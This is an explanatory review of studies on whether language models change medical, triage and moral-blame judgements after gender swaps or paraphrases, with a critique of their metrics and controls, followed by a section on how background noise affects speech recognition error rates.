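Part of the chest pain result could reflect a real difference in risk, since heart attacks are more common in men for much of adult life. But emergency staff have often underestimated heart disease in women, and models may have picked up that error from medical writing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody knows the correct level for the swapped patient.

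The results by age don't fit well with the first explanation, that the models are tracking the risk of heart attack. If they were, the gap should shrink in old age, when women's risk catches up with men's. Instead, Gemini's ratio rises from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those aged 65 and over, and GPT-4.1-Nano's rises from 0.80 to 1.68. DeepSeek's ratio peaks between 45 and 64, and the other two models show no clear trend. These ratios cover every kind of complaint, though, so they don't settle the question for chest pain.

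Some common fairness checks would miss DeepSeek's lean. The researchers compared actual hospital admission rates for men and women whom the model had assigned to the same urgency level. DeepSeek's largest gap was 1.3 percentage points, tied for the smallest among the five models. A net lean of 4.4 points is too small to change those admission rates much, but it affects individual patients near the border between two levels.

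*EQUITRIAGE* cites an earlier study of more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, which found that the same presentation received a less severe score about 2.1% more often when the patient was female. *EQUITRIAGE* describes its own effects as much larger, but it compares a ratio with a percentage. If the Bordeaux figure is in percentage points, it falls between the net leans of Gemini (1.7) and DeepSeek (4.4).

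### Is it the gender or the name?

The main *EQUITRIAGE* test changes name and gender together, so the researchers also changed gender alone on the two models that rated women as less urgent. In another test, they changed only the name, replacing it with one from the same gender and racial group, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah".

For DeepSeek, changing only the gender gave a ratio of 1.57, changing only the name gave 1.02, and changing both gave 2.15. The stated gender alone is therefore enough to produce the lean, and a matching name seems to strengthen it. The flip rates were similar in all three cases (11.0%, 9.9% and 12.0%), so they are almost no help in telling which change mattered.

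Changing only the gender flipped 19.2% of Gemini's decisions and changing only the name flipped 18.5%, but changing both flipped just 11.7%. Its decisions leaned against women only when both changed. The researchers suggest that a matching name and gender make the model more stable, and that the bias comes from the combination of the two.

A change of cloud service may explain the flip rates. The main Gemini run used one service, and the narrower swaps used another. The researchers report exactly three new outputs per case for the three narrower conditions, which implies that they did not rerun the original texts on the second service. Each comparison therefore changed the service as well as the text, and two services can run the same model slightly differently. The third condition, which removed name and gender but kept age, had a flip rate of 18.0%. Since three different edits all gave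 rates of 18% or 19%, the change of service they share is a likely cause. Extra random flips would also pull the ratio towards 1 and could hide part of a lean.

### Comparing models with doctors

MedPerturb was an early attempt to compare models and people on the same edits. It contains 800 medical texts, of which 100 are gender-swapped, 50 about cancer patients and 50 from a Reddit forum for medical questions. For each text, the models and people answered three yes-or-no questions about whether the patient should manage the problem at home, visit a clinic or emergency department, or get a test, referral or other medical resource. The models were GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, all now old. The people, whom the paper calls clinicians, were 36 medical students.

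Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that gender and style edits affect the models more than the humans. They base this on mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the original text reveals about the answer to the edited one:

MI = Σ P(a, b) × log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Here, a is the answer before the edit, b is the answer after it, and the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. Higher values are supposed to mean more stable decisions, and the humans scored higher in nearly every comparison.

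This measure has a serious weakness here, because it is low whenever a model or student gives nearly the same answer to every case. Suppose a model says "no" to home care for 98 patients out of 100 and never changes an answer after the edit. Its mutual information is about 0.14 bits. A student who says "yes" to half the patients and flips on 20% of them is far less stable but scores about 0.28 bits. The models in MedPerturb almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended tests, so they would have scored low even if they had never flipped. The result does not establish that they were more sensitive than the students or show whether any change favoured men or women.

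In the same paper, asking all three questions at once instead of separately changed between 11% and 21% of the answers, depending on the model and question. A later reanalysis of the dataset compares its gender swaps with ordinary rewording.

### A larger test with physicians

*Sense and Sensitivity* repeats the comparison with ten physicians who average 12 years of experience. It uses the same three questions, which it credits to *The Medium is the Message* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group on how non-clinical details affect models' medical decisions. Three physicians read each version of a case, and no physician read more than one version of the same case. The majority answer on the original text counts as the correct answer for both the original and edited versions.

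The study measures changes in accuracy rather than flip rates, so flips from wrong to right can cancel out flips from right to wrong. After the gender swap, average accuracy over the three questions fell by 3.0 percentage points for GPT-4o, 2.7 for Llama-3.3-70B, 2.2 for MedGemma-27B and 2.3 for the physicians. The physicians' accuracy would probably drop even if gender had no effect on them, because each physician's answer on an original text helps form the majority answer that is treated as correct, while their answer on the edited text does not.

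The swap might also have changed the right answer in some cases, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. The table gives the change in accuracy on those cases, in percentage points.

| | Manage at home | Visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | −2.9 | +1.4 | −0.9 |
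| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −3.0 | −13.8 | −11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.0 | −23.1 | −18.7 |

The physicians look stable in this table largely because the selection removed every case on which their majority answer changed. Before this selection, the majority answer differed between the original and swapped versions in 23% of cases for home care, 10% for a visit and 11% for tests. Different physicians read the two versions, so ordinary disagreement between doctors may explain most of this. Still, a flip rate of 10% or 20% on triage questions isn't unique to language models.

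Three of the models lost little accuracy and two lost a lot, though the large losses may have little to do with gender. On the question of a visit, DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 82.8% on the original texts and 59.6% on the gender-swapped ones. It also scored 59.5% when the rewrite removed gender, and 61.8% and 59.0% on two rewrites that changed only the patient's tone. The tone rewrites cover a different mix of cases, so the comparison is rough. Still, because its score dropped to about 60% after every kind of rewrite, the model is probably reacting to something the rewrites have in common. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

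### Looking for a direction in the physician study

*Sense and Sensitivity* also tests whether models consistently favor one gender by comparing their accuracy on patients who were originally women and patients who were originally men. Most of the gaps are too small to distinguish from zero. The paper singles out MedGemma for consistently disadvantaging women on the visit question, where its accuracy was 8.5 points lower for originally female patients before the swap and 5.5 points lower after it.

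That pattern is poor evidence of gender bias. After the swap, the patients who were originally women appear in the text as men. If the word "female" had made MedGemma do worse, the disadvantage should have moved to the patients who were originally men. Instead it mostly stayed with the same cases, which suggests that those cases were harder for some other reason.

The intervals for a few other gaps also exclude zero. For example, after the swap, Llama was 5.1 points more accurate and GPT-4o 3.4 points more accurate about a visit for patients who were originally women. But the table makes many such comparisons, and a few intervals would exclude zero by chance. The results give no clear sign that any of the five models consistently favours one gender.

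### Blame in personal stories

Sharma and colleagues took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They kept only stories that involved one other person and had at least 70% agreement among the forum's readers. GPT-4o rewrote each story in four versions, one for each combination of the narrator's and the other person's gender (male or female). Four models then judged whether the narrator was at fault.

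A flip favours women if the narrator avoids blame only as a woman, or is blamed only when the other person is a woman. The table's last column is the share of all comparisons that flipped in women's favour minus the share that flipped against them.

| Model | Flip rate | Share of flips favouring women | Net lean, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.3% | 64% | 1.7 |
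| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.2% | 73% | 2.4 |
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 64% | 5.2 |

All four models lean towards women, whereas DeepSeek and Gemini leaned the other way in emergency triage. The effects are similar in size, at a few percentage points. The models are again not the newest. GPT-5 mini, for example, is from 2025.

Here too, random variation could account for many of the flips. Sharma and colleagues asked for five verdicts on each version of 150 stories. On average, 90% to 93% of GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched the majority for that text. If four of the five verdicts agree, 4 of the 10 pairs of verdicts differ, and if three agree, 6 of the 10 differ. GPT-5 mini's agreement therefore implies that two verdicts on an identical story differ 10% to 20% of the time, and its flip rate after a gender change was 10.7%. For DeepSeek, the same calculation gives 6% to 12%,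 against a flip rate of 6.3%. Only Llama and Qwen flipped more often than random variation would explain, assuming the main test sampled verdicts in the same way. As with triage, the main evidence that gender matters is the consistent direction of the flips.

### Whose gender matters

Sharma and colleagues changed the genders of both the narrator and the other person, so they could test each role separately. They used a statistical model to estimate how gender changes the odds that a language model blames the narrator in the same story. Making the narrator a woman reduced those odds by 9% to 52%, depending on the language model. Making the other person a woman had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by 2.7 to 9.2, even though the models were not judging that person.

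Those multipliers look much bigger than the net leans in the table because they describe odds, not percentages, and compare versions of the same story. For most stories, one verdict was much more likely than the other. The language models blamed the narrator in only 4% to 25% of cases, so even a large change in odds altered few answers.

When asked about the other person directly, the models rated a woman as more reasonable and more deserving of sympathy than a man in the same position, by about half a point or less on a ten-point scale. The extra blame was also more common in stories where the forum's readers had blamed the narrator. Readers had blamed the narrator in 44% of the stories where Llama did so only when the other person was a woman, compared with 17% of the stories where its verdict stayed the same. Some flips therefore moved a lenient model towards the readers' judgement, but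 the model was still inconsistent because it excused the same behaviour when the other person was a man.

Romantic relationships complicate the result because swapping one partner's gender also changes the type of couple, as it did with the husband and wife in the cancer case. In one of the paper's examples, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because of the cost. All four models excuse him when the partner is his boyfriend, but three blame him when the partner is his girlfriend.

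Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 stories that were clearly not about romance. A female counterpart still multiplied the odds of blame by about 2 to 4 across the four models, though the largest increase was smaller than in the original analysis. The leniency towards female narrators remained significant in three models and narrowly missed significance in Qwen. So the type of couple can explain only part of the original effect.

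## Is it the pronoun, or would any rewording do the same?

If a model's diagnosis changes when "he" becomes "she", the model may have reacted to the patient's gender, or its answers may change after almost any edit. Asking the same question several times doesn't settle which, because it shows only how much the answers vary by chance, not how they vary with wording. Yang and colleagues argue that a swap test can't separate these explanations without a control, much as a drug trial needs a placebo.

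Yang and colleagues draw on the study of cause and effect in medicine. Researchers can change a patient's gender in a text only by changing words that express it, such as the pronouns or a "Gender: male" line, and a model may react differently to each. Epidemiologists use the term "treatment variation irrelevance" for the assumption that every version of a treatment has the same effect. Where that assumption fails, "the effect of gender" has no single value. Yang and colleagues therefore test the narrower question of whether swapping the gendered words changes the output more than an edit of similar size that shouldn't matter.

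### Building the control

Their main control is a paraphrase that changes as much of the text as the swap does. They measure the share of a text's tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) that the swap changes. GPT-5.2 then gets up to 50 attempts to reword the original so that the share of tokens changed is within half a percentage point of the swap's. In one message, a patient describes "a somewhat intense ache" in her arms after sneezing. Changing "28F" to "28M" alters one of the message's 58 tokens, and the matched paraphrase also alters one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

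Bigger rewordings cause more flips. Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 6% of cases about managing a problem at home when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, and on 14% when they changed 60%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a complete rewrite would therefore understate the effect of gender.

A simpler control adds the same irrelevant sentence to every text, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." This sentence is easy to write, but it stays the same size however large or small the edit under test is. Irrelevant text can also change a model's output considerably. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), inserting repeated, irrelevant or paraphrased text into medical cases changed between 8.3% and 31.7% of diagnoses.

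The weakest control is to leave the text unchanged and sample the model's answer repeatedly. This isn't enough, because a model can answer the same prompt consistently and still be sensitive to its phrasing. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to rank 20 genes from the same data, using two similarly worded prompts. For some models, each prompt produced nearly the same list every time, but the two prompts' lists had little in common.

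### Diagnosis and triage with a control

Yang and colleagues first tried the paraphrase baseline on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They removed questions where gender was clinically relevant, which left 919 patient descriptions. They tested two models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

| Model | Flip rate, gender swap | Flip rate, matched paraphrase | One-sided p-value |
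|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

The paper's main result, that a gender swap has no more effect than a paraphrase, comes from the 8B model, where the gap of 0.8 percentage points is about seven patients. The 70B model shows a gender effect of about thirteen patients above the paraphrase baseline, and a comparison of its answer probabilities supports this (p = 0.016).

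A real gender effect of one or two points in both models would fit both of these results, even though they seem to conflict. The 8B model's gap of 0.8 points has a p-value of 0.27, which implies a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points either way, so its true excess could be as high as 3 points.

Yang and colleagues then reanalysed MedPerturb, which had concluded that gender and style edits affect language models more than people. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on the same 100 cases and three triage questions. The two gender edits swapped or removed gender, and the two style edits added uncertain or colourful language. Four edits, three questions, five measures of change and two models made 120 tests against the paraphrase baseline.

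After correction for multiple testing, only five tests were significant, all for colourful language on the 8B model. None of the 60 gender tests was significant, and the gender edits did not have a larger effect than the irrelevant sentence.

With repeated sampling, however, the edit changed the answers more than chance would explain in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Two of these were gender swaps on the 70B model, for the questions about home care and about tests or referrals. But 12 of the 14, including both gender swaps, were no longer significant when compared against the paraphrase baseline. So swapping gender affected the 70B model, but not detectably more than rewording did. The two tests also use different statistics, and Yang and colleagues don't claim to know how much of the drop in significant results comes from the choice of control.

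To check that the method could detect an effect, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the 8B model and 96% for the 70B model, far above the baseline. The method is therefore not completely insensitive, but detecting an effect this large is weak evidence that it would detect a small one.

### Large shifts that did not survive

In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues published DiscrimEval, a set of hypothetical decisions about people, to look for discrimination in Anthropic's Claude 2.0. Yang and colleagues used 70 of its scenarios with the same two Llama models. Their reference was a white 60-year-old man, and each of their 14 comparisons changed his gender, race or age.

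The effects are average shifts in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". On the 70B model, making the person Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Making the person a woman raised the log-odds by 0.33. But none of the 14 comparisons was significant against the paraphrase baseline on either model.

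This null result is weaker evidence against discrimination than it appears, because none of the five measures records whether "yes" became more or less likely. Suppose that changing a person's race raises the log-odds by 1 in every scenario, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the rest. Both edits move the output equally far, so the tests would find little difference between them, even though only the change of race consistently favours one group. Ruling this out would require comparing the average signed shift after each demographic edit with that after its paraphrase.

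A consistent direction isn't conclusive on its own either, because rewording can also push the average one way. Yang and colleagues found this when they repeated a study of pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. How readily the model denied treatment differed significantly in 5 of 28 comparisons between racial and gender groups, and in 18 of 28 comparisons between texts and their paraphrases.

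### Professors and nurses

A fourth experiment keeps track of direction, and it does find gender bias. Yang and colleagues took biographies of real professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, and asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to choose between the two jobs. The model's score was the log-odds of "professor" against "nurse". They then swapped the gender in each biography and fitted a regression:

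change in score = β × direction + error

Direction is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, so β is the average effect of making the person a woman. This design partly protects against the effects of wording. If every edit pushed the model towards "professor", the effects of swaps in the two directions would cancel out. The regression also measured each change against the matched paraphrase.

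On 4,472 biographies, β was −0.52 for the 8B model and −0.49 for the 32B model, so swapping to female pronouns multiplies the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. If a model initially gave each of the two jobs a 50% probability, the swap would lower the probability of "professor" to about 38%.

Few biographies scored near that point. The scores had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, and at a score of 15 the model gives "professor" a probability above 99.9999%, so subtracting 0.5 makes no practical difference. A swap to female can change the answer only if the original score was between 0 and 0.5. If the scores followed a bell curve centred on zero, only 1.0% to 1.3% of biographies would fall in that range. The true share is probably smaller, since most biographies clearly describe one job or the other. The measured flip rates were only 0.6 and 0.7 percentage points higher after a gender swap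 than after a paraphrase.

### What the flip rate leaves out

Because flip rates miss shifts like these, Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities for each input instead. Their preferred measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). If P is the model's probability distribution over the answers before the edit and Q is the distribution after it, then:

M = (P + Q) / 2

JSD = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

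KL(P, M) = Σ P(k) × log₂ [ P(k) / M(k) ]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and the sum runs over the possible answers k. JSD is 0 when the edit changes nothing and 1 when the two distributions have no overlap. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the JSD is about 0.02.

The choice of measure matters most in small samples. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate for the 8B model was no longer significant (p = 0.09), but the JSD result still was (p = 0.00002). In simulations where Yang and colleagues knew the true effect size, JSD reliably detected moderate effects. Flip rate and mutual information, the measure used in the original MedPerturb study, rarely detected effects more often than the 5% expected by chance. When 99 of 100 answers were the same, as with Llama 3.1 8B's recommendations for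 tests or referrals, mutual information detected no effect of any size.

JSD can also miss shifts in the biographies, because even a sizeable shift in log-odds barely changes the probabilities when the model is nearly certain. A uniform shift of 0.5 would give a JSD of about 0.01 at the boundary and almost nothing far from it. So few biographies lie near the boundary that such a shift could hardly produce the average excess of 0.004 to 0.005, so some biographies must have moved by much more than 0.5. Regression works on the log-odds directly, so it uses all the biographies and also gives the direction of the shift.

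As with the 2018 sentiment systems, a tiny p-value here doesn't mean a large effect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, describes a similar problem with one common effect size. This measure divides the average shift by how much the shifts vary, so it becomes large if a model shifts every respondent's score by the same tiny amount. The researchers therefore also divide the shift by the spread of scores among real people. A similar calculation for the biographies, using the spread of the model's own scores, puts the gender effect at about 3% of a standard deviation. The effect is certainly real, but it would change nothing for most of these people.

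### How much can a null result prove?

A paraphrase is a good control only if it preserves the meaning, and Yang and colleagues concede that no rewording of a medical case is guaranteed to do that. For example, in their matched paraphrase for the colourful version of the sneezing case, the patient asks whether to "consider this urgent", which she never asked in the original. A triage model could reasonably change its answer because of that question. When paraphrases add meaning, answers flip too often in the baseline, which makes the test too strict.

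This is a bigger problem for the style edits than for the gender edits, which usually change few tokens and had 98% of their paraphrases match the target size. For larger edits, most paraphrases changed too little, which makes the test more lenient. The five significant results for colourful language may therefore be somewhat inflated.

Matching the number of tokens also doesn't guarantee that two edits are equally disruptive. "He" and "she" are among the most common words in English and fit the same places in a sentence, so swapping them may disturb a model less than replacing "somewhat" with "fairly". In that case, a real gender effect could raise the flip rate for pronoun swaps just enough to match the rate for the other edit.

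The samples are also small. If only one of the two rewordings, the swap or the paraphrase, flipped the answer in ten of 100 cases, it would have to be the swap in nearly all ten to pass the corrected threshold. A gender effect of four or five percentage points could easily be missed. JSD is more sensitive, and it didn't detect a gender effect in MedPerturb either. That makes a large effect unlikely on these two models, which date from 2024, but doesn't rule out a smaller one. JSD is hard to apply to many newer commercial systems because it needs answer probabilities, which some of them, such as Claude, don't provide.

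Several of MedPerturb's creators published *Sense and Sensitivity* four months after the critique. It still concludes that language models are more sensitive than physicians to gender and tone. None of its four edits is a neutral paraphrase, and it doesn't cite Yang and colleagues, but its results fit their argument rather well. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when the patient's tone became more colourful, more than three times the drop after a gender swap.

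The two papers also make different comparisons. Physicians are the right benchmark for deciding whether a model's answers are consistent enough for medical advice. But a model can be less consistent than a physician without being especially sensitive to gender, so a paraphrase is the better benchmark for deciding whether gender causes its answers to change.

### How much does wording matter by itself?

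Older studies found large effects from changing the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes one in which the accuracy of Llama-2-70B-chat differed by 45 percentage points between its best and worst prompts. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of language model research in psychology, cites cases where trivial changes, such as relabelling the answer options, altered over 70% of answers.

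Part of the variation between wordings came from how the answers were scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on benchmark questions using 12 differently worded templates. When scoring used only the option label to which the model gave the highest probability, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model compared the full answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

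A model used as a judge can also be sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two models that picked the better of two responses. When the instructions were reworded, one model kept the same preference on only eight of ten questions, and the other on only seven. But comparing an answer with a known solution is easier than choosing between two responses, and Hua and colleagues also had people check the marking.

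Those human checks show that accuracy can stay steady even when rewording changes which questions the model gets right. For 27% of questions, the model was right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others.

More recent studies also find that rewording can change many answers with little effect on accuracy. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), a test of four systems that answer questions about tissue slides, paraphrasing changed 8% to 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording changed 5% to 22% of ratings on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and 3% to 38% of breast density ratings. The model whose density ratings changed most gained only 1.3 points of accuracy. One type of edit made with *perturber* (2026), a tool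 for making harmless edits, changed about fifty answers per model on a science benchmark but barely changed accuracy.

The figures also depend on how many paraphrases the researchers try. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on factual questions it had originally answered correctly. After one paraphrase, GPT-5 got 4.5% to 9.9% of them wrong, depending on the questions and the test setting. With five paraphrases, it got 11.9% to 26.0% wrong at least once. The paraphrases came from a generator built to expose weaknesses, so ordinary rewording would probably cause fewer errors.

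The errors seem to be concentrated in certain questions, while the rest are answered correctly under almost any phrasing. If each paraphrase independently had a 9.8% chance of causing an error, about 40% of questions would fail at least once in five attempts, but only 25% did in that set.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses an even stricter standard, counting a problem as solved only if the model answers every paraphrase correctly. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of one set of maths problems in their original wording, but only 70% by this standard. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical image models, similarly counts a flip if any of several paraphrases changes the answer. Neither paper's results are directly comparable with the 14.1% on MedQA, which comes from a single paraphrase of each case.

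Outputs are much more stable on some tasks. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added narrative content to rule-based decisions made by models including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision changed in only 194 of 6,734 pairs (2.9%), with 88 going from "deny" to "approve" and 106 the other way. Clear rules probably help because they leave fewer borderline cases where a change of wording could alter the decision.

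*PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse stored information about a user, also found little change after paraphrasing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate on one test went from 36% to 34%, and GPT-5.2's rate on another stayed at 52%. These are totals over only 50 samples, however, so some individual results could have flipped without changing the totals much.

For a patient, a diagnosis that changes with a synonym is no more reliable than one that changes with a pronoun. On MedQA, the 8B model changed about one answer in seven after a small rewording of one sentence. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* calls this instability disqualifying in the clinic, where the same case must get the same diagnosis. The cause still matters for fairness, because changes caused by wording may affect men and women alike, whereas a consistent bias, such as DeepSeek-V3.1's tendency in *EQUITRIAGE*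 to rate women as less urgent, puts the extra risk on one group.

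## How much does background noise harm speech recognition?

Background noise, unlike a pronoun swap, can hide some of the evidence for the right answer. Even so, when researchers add noise to clean recordings of people reading aloud, the best recent recognisers make few extra errors until the noise is about as powerful as the speech. On online videos with real background noise, even the best systems get more than one word in ten wrong.

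### How a recogniser turns sound into text

Most recognisers first convert the recording into a spectrogram, which shows the sound's power at each frequency over time. A vowel appears as strong bands at low and middle frequencies, an "s" as a weaker patch of hiss at high frequencies, and a "t" as a brief silence followed by a short burst.

A neural network called the encoder then condenses the spectrogram into a sequence of numerical summaries. The two NVIDIA recognisers described in *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025) produce one summary for every 80 milliseconds of sound.

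A second network, the decoder, turns these summaries into text. The simplest decoders choose each piece of text independently, which makes them prone to linguistic mistakes (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026, *Too Good to Be True*). Others, such as the one in OpenAI's Whisper, also use the words they have already produced. If noise covers the "h" in "turn off the heating", the rest of the word also fits "eating" and "seating", but these decoders have learned that "heating" is much more likely after "turn off the". The preceding words don't help when both candidates are plausible, as with "fifteen" and "fifty" in a departure time.

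### What noise covers up

Noise adds power to the spectrogram, which hides the pattern of a speech sound wherever the noise is stronger than the sound. Vowels carry most of the power in speech, so noise usually hides consonants first, and many pairs of words differ in only one consonant.

Noise can also resemble a particular speech sound. *Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Comparison With Human Perception Results* (2016) tested an older type of recogniser on consonants in white noise, a steady hiss with equal power at every frequency. At about 0 dB and below, the recogniser labelled most of the consonants "s", probably because an "s" is also a hiss. Human listeners made different mistakes.

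A fan's hum constantly covers the same frequencies. Competing speech comes and goes, so parts of the speaker's voice get through the gaps, but the competing speech shares that voice's frequency range and consists of real words. Music often concentrates its power in separate notes, which leaves some frequencies clear.

Echo works differently because it consists of the speaker's own voice. Walls reflect each sound back late, so it overlaps with the next one. For *RIR-Mega-Speech*, a collection of recordings with simulated echo, Goswami (2026) listened to eight of the recordings that a recogniser had transcribed worst. The errors included "bad" for "bat" and "zit" for "sit", and the recogniser left out short words such as "the" and "to".

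### Error rates at different noise levels

Sekoyan and colleagues tested the two NVIDIA recognisers on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings. They added samples of music and noise at set signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) and measured the word error rate (WER).

| SNR | Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 | Canary-1B-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dB | 1.92% | 2.18% |
| 50 dB | 1.92% | 2.16% |
| 25 dB | 1.96% | 2.01% |
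| 10 dB | 2.15% | 2.29% |
| 5 dB | 2.62% | 2.80% |
| 0 dB | 4.82% | 5.08% |
| −5 dB | 12.21% | 19.38% |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 100 dB, the noise is too faint to matter. At 10 dB, Parakeet makes only about one more error per 430 words than it does at 100 dB. At −5 dB, where the noise has about three times the power of the speech, Parakeet gets one word in eight wrong. Canary's error rate stays close to Parakeet's down to 0 dB but is much higher below that, so a test in moderate noise would have missed the main difference between them.

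Canary does slightly better at 25 dB than at 100 dB. Sekoyan and colleagues suggest that a little noise helps because Canary's training recordings contained some. But the difference is only about one word in 600, so it may not need an explanation.

The error rate depends on echo as well as the SNR. Goswami also started from LibriSpeech, added echo using about 5,000 simulations of how rooms reflect sound, and tested Whisper small. On 1,500 recordings, the WER rose from 5.2% without echo to 7.7% with it. The WER rose with longer echoes, from about 6% when sound took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to fade by 60 dB to about 10% when it took 1.0 to 1.2 seconds.

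Goswami then added white noise at 10 to 15 dB to 500 of the echoing recordings, and Whisper small's WER reached 31%. Parakeet's was about 2% at 10 dB. Whisper small is an older and weaker recogniser, but the type of noise probably matters too. White noise is equally strong at all frequencies, while speech is weak at high ones, so at a given SNR white noise hides more of the weak, high-pitched consonants than music or traffic would. Echo had also already blurred the speech. Goswami didn't test white noise without echo, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

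### Music and noise in real recordings

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tested about 40 speech recognisers on clips from online videos that already had background sound. At least three people checked and corrected each clip's transcript. The researchers work at Hume AI, which sells voice technology, and the recognisers came from other developers.

| Background | WER, ten best systems | Median WER, all systems |
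|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.63% to 3.96% | 4.84% |
| Noise (such as crowd chatter, traffic or a restaurant) | 12.46% to 19.51% | 20.45% |

CrisperWhisper, a modified version of Whisper, had the biggest gap, with a WER of 7.33% on music and 57.20% on noise. Ayllon and colleagues conclude that recognisers can largely separate speech from music but not from the babble of other voices, because babble is also speech.

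That explanation is plausible, but this comparison doesn't establish it. The two sets of clips contain different people saying different things, and the noise may simply have been louder than the music. The noise category also includes traffic, which isn't speech. The two sets total only about 40 minutes. A better test would mix babble and music into the same recordings at the same SNR.

Still, these are among the most recent figures for real background noise, and the test covers both open models and commercial systems from Google, Microsoft and ElevenLabs. In mid-2026, background music was a minor problem for the best recognisers, but restaurant noise could still cause serious errors in a transcript.

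### From audiobooks to web audio

Older recognisers coped much worse with noise, partly because of their training data. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) give a short history in *Omnilingual ASR*, which presents a Meta recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. Mid-20th-century systems could recognise only digits or a few scripted words. By the 2010s, neural networks had greatly improved accuracy, and researchers had a common standard for English in LibriSpeech.

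LibriSpeech consists of people reading books aloud, mostly in quiet rooms. When a recogniser is trained on one part of it and tested on another, the speech is similar in both, so its score is little help in predicting how well it would work in a noisy café.

OpenAI took a different approach with Whisper, released in 2022. Radford and colleagues trained it on hundreds of thousands of hours of web audio, using whatever transcripts came with it. The recordings varied widely in speaker, microphone and background sound, and many of the transcripts were imperfect.

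"Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" compares Whisper with recognisers trained on LibriSpeech using effective robustness, an idea from image recognition. It measures how much better a model does on unfamiliar test sets than its score on a standard test set would predict. The models trained on LibriSpeech had low word error rates on LibriSpeech but much higher ones on other test sets. One version of Whisper had about the same LibriSpeech score as wav2vec 2.0, a Facebook recogniser trained on audiobooks, but made less than half as many errors on average across other English test sets.

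Part of that gap comes from using LibriSpeech as the standard. Wav2vec 2.0 had trained on LibriSpeech and Whisper had not, so Whisper's equal score there showed that it handled unfamiliar recordings well. The comparison showed that a good LibriSpeech score could greatly overstate a recogniser's general ability. This mattered because researchers had been using such scores to claim human-level accuracy.

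The same pattern appears when the unfamiliar condition is noise. In the test by de Oliveira and colleagues, wav2vec 2.0 and the small "base" version of Whisper had similar WERs on clean speech (3.9% and 2.6%), but their WERs rose to 29.8% and 14.6% in noise. Training data may not explain the whole difference, because wav2vec 2.0 also has a simpler decoder.

For many languages, the available training data is still mostly read speech, like audiobooks. Keren and colleagues note that some of the collections covering the most languages consist largely of religious recordings, including Bible readings, with little variety in subject or style. A recogniser trained mainly on these may have the same weakness in noise as the early English systems.

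### Do people make fewer errors?

If a listener can make out a word that a recogniser gets wrong, the recording contained enough information to identify the word, and the recogniser failed to use it. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving people and recognisers the same noisy speech.

De Oliveira and colleagues did this with 20 listeners and 30 recordings, each about 11 seconds long, with SNRs between −2.5 and 10 dB. The listeners could pause and replay the recordings, and each transcribed three with noise and three without. The table converts the paper's accuracy figures into WERs. Each recording's WER is capped at 100% because Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase many times, and one such transcript can distort the average.

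| | WER, clean | WER, noise | Increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 4.9% | 14.4% | 9.5 |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.0 |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 1.9% | 5.9% | 4.0 |
| Whisper base | 2.6% | 14.6% | 12.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.9% | 29.8% | 25.9 |
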